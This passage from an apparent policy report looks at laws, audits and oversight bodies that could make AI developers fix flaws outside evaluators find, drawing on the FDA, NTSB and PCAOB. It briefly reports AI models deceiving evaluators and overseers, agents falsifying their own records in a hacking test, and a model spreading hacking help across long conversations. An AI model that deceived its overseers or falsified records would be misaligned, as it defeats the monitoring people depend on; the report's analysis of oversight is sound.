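A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most findings don't qualify as incidents, so these deadlines don't create a general duty to respond to dangerous findings.

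SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt or killed. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

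That exclusion is sensible, because otherwise every successful red-teaming exercise would require an incident report, and developers would have a reason to commission fewer of them. But it also means that a developer needn't report deception that an evaluator uncovers in a test designed to find it.

Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real programmer during UK AISI's test would probably not qualify either, because UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and the model deceived outsiders, not Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records in a test of hacking skill that OpenAI hadn't designed to bring out deception. OpenAI's duty to report this would depend on whether the falsification showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

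Members of the public can report incidents too, so an evaluator could file a report. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law. Even if a finding led to a report and a prompt repair, the Belfer Center might find no evidence of either.

### Audits in Illinois

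Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had also sought audits in California and New York, but neither state enacted those provisions.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must look for material gaps.

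This is an advance on self-reporting, but auditing a company's compliance is different from testing its model. Larkfield's framework requires strong safeguards only above a level of hacking skill that Larkfield chose. An auditor could correctly report that Larkfield had followed its framework while the model kept helping with Harrow's requests. As Stelling and colleagues observe, new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies accountable, so a company with a weak framework can pass an audit more easily.

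The auditor may well look beyond the paperwork, since Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as covering model risks and mitigations. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, which would rule out Goodfire as Anthropic's auditor if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, but such a summary could easily omit an individual flaw and what became of it.

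The official summary of the Illinois law lists rules on auditors' access, reporting, record-keeping and publication, but no deadline for fixing problems an auditor finds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so evaluators can't sue under it if a company ignores their findings.

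### Europe's power to demand repairs

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws because all generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. This fairly describes the Act's routine duties, since Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, mitigate those risks and report serious incidents.

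The European Commission has stronger powers in reserve. Under Article 93, if its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. An outside evaluator's report doesn't trigger these powers by itself. The evaluator would first have to interest the Commission, which would then decide whether to investigate.

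The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluation of these models. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

### Voluntary federal testing

The US government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the testing framework it finalised in August. The Federation of American Scientists criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors because they don't depend on developers' money and could work with classified material.

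The voluntary system may be less optional than it looks. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was truly voluntary as an open question. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill requiring approval before release as formalising, in effect, what the administration already did. If so, developers may be fixing models to satisfy officials under a process whose rules outsiders can't read.

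The White House has also set dates for its accord with AI companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. By the end of January, they are to have minimum internal standards for safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish.

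### Bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues report that three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent verification organisations to evaluate models.
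- Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

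A regulator that can block a release can in effect require repairs, because a developer whose model failed a test would presumably have to fix it and pass a second test before selling it. This would do less for flaws that evaluators find after release, as university groups usually do. For those, the regulator would need the power to suspend a model already in use, and someone would need to make sure the regulator read the evaluators' reports.

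None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside them. The original FRONTIER Act instead emphasized uniform national standards, including for independent audits, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has supported mandatory outside review.

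Industry support doesn't guarantee that a bill will get a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, about six months after the first Illinois audits fell due.

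## How other industries turn findings into repairs

Some American regulators already have the kind of power those bills would create. A meat inspector can stop a production line, and the nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down. The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and drew on those sectors for the five mechanisms it recommends. The table covers one American body from each sector.

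| Body | What it may inspect | Time to reply | Who checks the repair | What it publishes | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Safety and Inspection Service (meat and poultry) | Every carcass at slaughter, and processing plants on every shift | In effect, until the plant wants to restart | Its own inspectors | Inspection data and enforcement reports | The plant can't sell its meat |
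| Food and Drug Administration (drugs and most other food) | Factories and products | Usually 15 working days after a warning letter | Its own inspectors, usually on a new visit | Warning letters and notices that a case is closed | Seizure, court orders, fines or prosecution |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear plants, through inspectors based on site | Normally 30 days after a formal violation notice | Its own inspectors | Inspection reports, without security details | Fines or an order to shut down |
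| National Transportation Safety Board | Accidents, with power to demand evidence | 90 days for the transportation secretary, no legal deadline for companies | Its staff, mainly from the replies | Recommendations and its verdicts on the replies | Only bad publicity |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Firms that audit listed companies | 12 months to fix weak quality controls | Its own staff | Most findings, but not quality-control criticisms that the firm fixes in time | Publication, fines or a ban on auditing listed companies |

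### Inspectors who can stop production

Meat inspection leaves the least time between a finding and a repair. Federal inspectors work inside slaughterhouses, which can't sell meat without the inspectors' mark. An inspector who finds a dirty machine can tag it out of use until it is clean. The plant loses money every hour the machine is out of use, so it doesn't need a deadline to clean it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works more slowly. At the end of an inspection, its staff list any problems they saw on Form 483. According to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on best practices*, companies don't have to reply, but the FDA recommends that those that do reply within 15 business days. Hogan Lovells writes in *FDA issues guidance on responding to Form 483 observations* that the FDA will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to read a drug maker's late reply.

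The FDA sends warning letters about violations serious enough to lead to enforcement. Under its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024), the company usually has 15 working days to reply in writing, and the FDA posts the letter online. A company that thinks it has broken no rule can send its reasons and evidence, and it can ask the FDA to post its reply too. Under the Belfer Center's definition, a rebuttal does not count as a response, so an FDA-style record would be fairer to a developer with a sound objection.

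The FDA ends a case with a close-out letter, which it issues only after its staff verify the correction, usually with a follow-up inspection. A company's promise to fix the problem, or even its report that it has done so, is not enough. Judging by the public record, OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent would still be an open case under this standard, because OpenAI mentioned no second attempt to break in.

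The FDA is particularly wary of website corrections because a company can delete an illegal health claim in a minute and put it back the next day. The agency may decline to close a case based on a corrected page alone, and it looks for evidence that the company will keep complying. AI safeguards deserve the same suspicion, since a developer can weaken a filter as easily as it installed one.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rarely has to negotiate for access because it bases inspectors at the plants. After a formal violation notice, the operator normally has to explain the cause, the correction and when it will fully comply. For minor problems, the commission usually lets the operator log the fault in its own repair system, and inspectors later check a sample of the log to see whether the repairs were made. This approach would suit AI developers, who receive far too many small bug reports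 for outsiders to follow up on each one, but only if inspectors could read the log.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms. Congress created it in 2002, after auditors had approved the accounts of companies that turned out to be fraudulent. When PCAOB staff criticise a firm's quality controls, the firm has 12 months to fix the problems. The board publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to fix them to the board's satisfaction in that time.

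That threat gives firms a strong incentive to act. But the law hides every case in which an audit firm fixed its quality controls in time, so the published criticisms alone would give the impression that firms never do. In the accounts that AI developers publish, by contrast, almost every flaw ends in a repair.

### The Transportation Safety Board

Today's AI evaluators have most in common with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can't order a repair either. It investigates accidents, determines their probable cause, and recommends changes to whoever is best placed to make them, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or a railway. It can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline, but it can subpoena evidence, which gives it much better access than most AI evaluators have.

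The NTSB relies on tracking replies. Under U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the secretary must answer each recommendation formally and in writing within 90 days. DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026), an internal order from July, sets a limit of 30 days for urgent ones. If the work isn't already complete, the department has three options:

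- adopt the recommendation in full, with a timeline;
- adopt part of it or an alternative, with reasons and a timetable;
- name the barriers that prevent adoption and explain them.

The department's agencies must also meet the NTSB at least quarterly to discuss recommendations that are still open, though they don't have to accept them.

NTSB staff assess each reply, and the board's members approve the assessment. PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from the federal pipeline and hazardous materials regulator, lists the labels for open cases: acceptable response, acceptable alternative, unacceptable response, response received, and awaiting response. The Belfer Center's count puts everything that falls short into a single category.

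The 90-day duty applies to the transportation secretary, but the NTSB can only urge companies to keep it informed. Many recipients need reminding. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* reports that in the year to September 2025, agency staff reviewed 121 responses and followed up 138 times by email or phone with recipients who had not replied. The lack of a duty on companies is the weakest part of the system as a model for AI, where nearly all the recipients would be companies.

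The system worked well after a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in September 2022, killing all ten people on board. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail, which allowed the mechanism to unscrew in flight. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle the mechanism. It also warned operators about an unapproved seal that made correct assembly harder. The NTSB closed the three recommendations in April 2026, three years and seven months after the crash.

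Anyone can look up what the NTSB asked for, what De Havilland did, and when the NTSB accepted the fix, but the public can rarely find all three for a flaw in an AI model.

The NTSB also publishes refusals. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists a case in which it had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to alert inspectors to the dangers of major changes at an airline, such as a merger or high staff turnover. The FAA replied that its daily broadcast to employees had described the accident in question, and it considered the matter finished. The NTSB pointed out that the broadcast came before the recommendation and didn't mention those dangers, and closed the case as unacceptable. The NTSB would probably also reject the response from Pendry, the invented developer that thanked an evaluator and promised to let the finding inform its research.

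Some repairs happen before the NTSB recommends anything. It recorded 356 of these "safety actions" and similar steps in 2025. For example, Boston's transit authority began installing cameras on its streetcars after investigators stressed how useful they would be. Because the NTSB keeps the record, such repairs stay visible, unlike Larkfield's uncredited filter.

The NTSB also notices when a repair fails. A commuter railcar caught fire near Philadelphia in February 2025, and four more fires followed in the same fleet. Two of them came after the operator's first attempts to reduce the risk, which an outsider who stopped following the case at the operator's first announcement would have counted as a success. The NTSB then issued three urgent recommendations.

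### Why 90% and 14% are not comparable

The NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable in 2025 and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 90.4%. Its website gives lower counts for the same year, 67 and 9, which would make the rate 88.2%. Both rates are higher than the older official figures. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 82.2% for 2008. The rate had stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% since 1988, so it is probably cumulative. The trade magazine ISHN also gave an average of more than 80% since the NTSB began, in *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* (about 2019).

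The NTSB's 90.4% rate covers only closed cases. If an agency gives an unacceptable reply and the NTSB keeps pressing, the case stays open and doesn't lower the rate. Comparing that rate with the Belfer Center's 14.0% therefore doesn't show that transport organisations are six times as responsive as AI companies.

The next table uses the NTSB's figures for the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard. In the last column, every open case with an unacceptable reply counts as a failure.

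| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable reply | Acceptance rate, closed cases | Acceptance rate, all three columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 | 60% | 12% |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 | 100% | 7% |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 | 100% | 12% |
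| All the department's agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 | 84% | 15% |

The highway agency had a perfect record on closed cases, but 62 of its replies were unacceptable. Including unresolved cases lowers the rate for all these bodies together from 84% to 15%, almost the same as the Belfer Center's figure. The 15% is unfair to them because it combines one year's closures with a backlog that built up over many years. Still, the choice of what to count could explain most of the apparent gap between the two industries.

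The NTSB also differs in accepting a repair when its own staff are satisfied, even if the recipient has published nothing. In the earlier notation, the Belfer Center measured f × d, the share of findings that developers fixed and documented, whereas the NTSB's rate is closer to f, the share fixed. The NTSB asks for a particular action, so a recipient knows what would satisfy it, while an AI evaluator may only describe a danger. The NTSB also usually follows a recommendation for several years, whereas no finding in the Belfer Center's study could have been more than about three and a half years old.

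Outside counts of the NTSB's recommendations show less success than its own. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the federal rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that over 25 years, nearly 25% of recommendations to the FAA were either closed as unacceptable or replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. A replacement suggests that the original recommendation came too late or achieved too little, though not necessarily that the FAA refused it.

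A fair comparison would apply the NTSB's method to the Belfer Center's 179 significant-risk findings. Without any new law, an association of evaluators could send each finding to the developer, allow 90 days for a reply, follow up with companies that didn't answer, and publish a verdict on each reply. A company could still ignore the request, but publishing "awaiting response" beside its name would give readers more information than they have now.

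### What the AI proposals include

Proposals for auditing AI have a lot to offer on access and verification, but less on making companies reply and repair.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Casper co-wrote with a large group that includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, defines four assurance levels for audits, with higher levels justifying more confidence in the result. At level 1, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can vouch mainly for a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced, but describes levels 3 and 4 as infeasible for now.

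Under the plan, an audit's conclusions would also lapse automatically when its assumptions stopped being true, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. An "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB could revoke a careless audit firm's accreditation, but this would not punish a developer for ignoring a careful audit. Developers would face more indirect pressure, partly from public buyers, who could require an audit before purchasing a model.

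An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Under the design in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, it would publish the basis for each finding, favourable or not, and keep checking the system after it went into use. Others would decide which risks call for regulation. A California law created an official designation for these organisations in September 2026, but it doesn't require developers to hire one.

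Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The discussions began with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in July modeling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

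A FINRA for AI with all those powers would do more to force repairs than the auditing plans do. If it only ran tests, it would be one more evaluator that companies could ignore. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." The tools she listed include measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities.

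The strictest repair rule comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which proposes that auditors question a developer's staff about research that AI helped to produce. Staff who can't explain the work without AI help would have to stop developing it, and hold any release that depends on it, until they can. Repeated failures would suspend their unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. The staff could appeal. A dangerous flaw in a model could trigger the same steps.

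Incidents may need a separate investigator. Leicht's *Send Them In* argues that the US government should be able to send someone into an AI company after an incident to report on what happened and what needs to change, which is close to the NTSB's job. METR could not insist on examining OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but an investigator with subpoena power could have.

### One finding in a complete system

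The example below returns to the Harrow Group's finding about Larkfield, this time under rules that combine these proposals. In it, a public board keeps a register of serious findings and can restrict a model's use. All the deadlines and results are invented, though the 15-day reply deadline roughly follows the FDA's practice.

| Day | What happens | Public register |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harrow reports that Larkfield's model helps with 31 of 50 hacking requests when a user spreads them over long conversations | Serious finding, awaiting reply |
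| 15 | Larkfield promises a filter that reads the whole conversation | Acceptable reply, repair due on day 30 |
| 30 | Larkfield installs the filter | Repair announced, awaiting retest |
| 40 | Harrow tries 50 new requests, and the model helps with 22 | Repair failed |
| 45 | The board limits the model's hacking-related features to vetted customers | Restricted until repaired |
| 75 | Larkfield retrains the model | Second repair announced |
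| 90 | Harrow tries 200 new requests, and the model helps with 8 | Closed after retest |
| Next release | Harrow repeats the test on the new model | Closed, or open again |

A customer who checked the register on day 41 would learn that the repair had failed, which she couldn't have learned from Larkfield's system card in the original story. The register contains no prompts, so it wouldn't show her how to carry out the attack.

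Larkfield could still dispute the finding on day 15 by arguing, as it did originally, that its model was below its framework's threshold. The register would show this as a rejection with reasons, and a panel that neither side had chosen would decide whether the finding was serious.

The last retest uses 200 requests because 50 would be too few to justify lifting the restriction. If the model had helped with 3 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. With 8 out of 200, the upper limit is about 8%. The board would have to set an acceptable rate in advance, since no retest can show that a flaw will never reappear.

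If every serious finding went through such a register, nearly all repairs would be public (d would be close to 100%), and researchers could measure the repair rate directly instead of guessing how many repairs companies hadn't disclosed.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Safety bodies in other industries do not always succeed. Aviation is one of the most closely supervised industries in the world, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without four critical bolts. A year later, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The transportation secretary acted immediately on the NTSB's first urgent recommendations. But in July 2026, six months after the final report made 50 recommendations, the NTSB's chairwoman said the country was "no closer today to addressing many of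 the serious safety gaps" behind the collision.

Those recommendations came after 67 people had died. An AI evaluator usually has to warn about harm that hasn't happened, so a developer can more easily dismiss the scenario as unrealistic. The FDA and the nuclear regulator also act before anyone is hurt, but they can point to rules that a company has broken, and few such rules exist for AI.

**Unsettled methods.** Engineers understand why bolts fail much better than anyone understands why AI models ignore instructions. Bodkin and colleagues note that existing certification schemes for people in fields such as nuclear power cover systems whose principles are well understood. American bank regulators, who have long supervised the use of mathematical models, left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance because the technology was too new and changing too fast.

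This is a serious objection to fining a developer for a score on a contested test, but a weak one to requiring a reply. The FAA and the NTSB disagree about what would make flying safer, and their exchange is still useful to readers. Developers can also understand some AI findings without an agreed science of evaluation, as OpenAI did when CAISI's attack exposed a problem in ChatGPT Agent. A sensible scheme would first require developers to reply and allow a retest, and would add penalties only for kinds of flaws that independent testers can reproduce.

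The seaplane recommendations took years to close, but the aircraft were still flying by then. An AI developer may replace a model within a few months, which could make a finding obsolete before anyone acts on it. The verification proposal addresses this by tying each finding to a particular version of the model and requiring a new assessment after an update.

If that rule applied to bad results as well as good ones, developers could dismiss a finding by releasing an update. Larkfield, for example, could release version 2 and announce that Harrow's finding concerned version 1. A favourable result should lapse with each update, because the new version may have new flaws, but an adverse result should stay open until someone has tested the new version for the same weakness. The register would then track the flaw from one model to the next, and developers that released updates often would face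 more retests.

Auditors could become as dependent on developers as today's evaluators are, and an industry-run standards body could go easy on its members. The PCAOB exists because the accounting profession had failed to supervise itself. To guard against capture, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

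Those rules would help, but they can't reproduce the NTSB's independence. The NTSB neither regulates the industry nor sells anything to it, and Congress funds it whether or not airlines like its reports. AI oversight could gain similar independence by having private evaluators run the tests and a publicly funded body keep the register and judge the replies. Harrow's finding would then stay on the register even if Larkfield refused to hire Harrow again.

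A full audit that cost $2 million would take 0.4% of revenue from an AI developer that earns $500 million a year, and 20% from one that earns $10 million. A rule that applied equally to both would protect the larger company from competition. Other industries adjust the burden. The PCAOB, for example, inspects the largest audit firms every year and most of the others every three years. Advocates of verification organisations want lawmakers to reserve these organisations for systems that could do severe or irreversible harm.

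Revenue alone would be a poor way to decide which companies have obligations, since a small developer can release a dangerous model. Every company should have to answer a serious finding, because a reply costs little. Full audits can wait until a company's models are capable or widely used enough to justify the expense.

**Publishing flaws.** A public register could help criminals, as could the shared reporting channel proposed for researchers. The register could omit methods of attack, as the nuclear regulator withholds security details, but an attacker who read "repair failed" would still know where to look. For the most dangerous flaws, the board could delay the entry for a fixed period, as the PCAOB does. It should then publish the entry even if the company has made the repair, which the PCAOB does not do, so that people can calculate how often companies succeed in making repairs.

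### Schemes that only look strict

A badly designed scheme could be worse than none if it reassured people without protecting them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that outside assessment could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

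The register in the Larkfield example could fail in similar ways. If it covered only catastrophic dangers, an evaluator who found that a model gave worse medical advice to some groups of patients would have nowhere to report it. If developers could choose which findings were serious enough to enter, the register would fill up with easy repairs. And if a closed entry gave a company a defence in court, Larkfield might value the certificate more than the repair, and people harmed by the remaining failures would find it harder to win compensation.

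The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about narrow scope also applies to the choice of what to measure. If a law rewarded companies for prompt replies, a company could meet its requirements without fixing the problem. Larkfield met its deadlines on days 15 and 30, but on day 40 its model still helped with 22 of the 50 requests.
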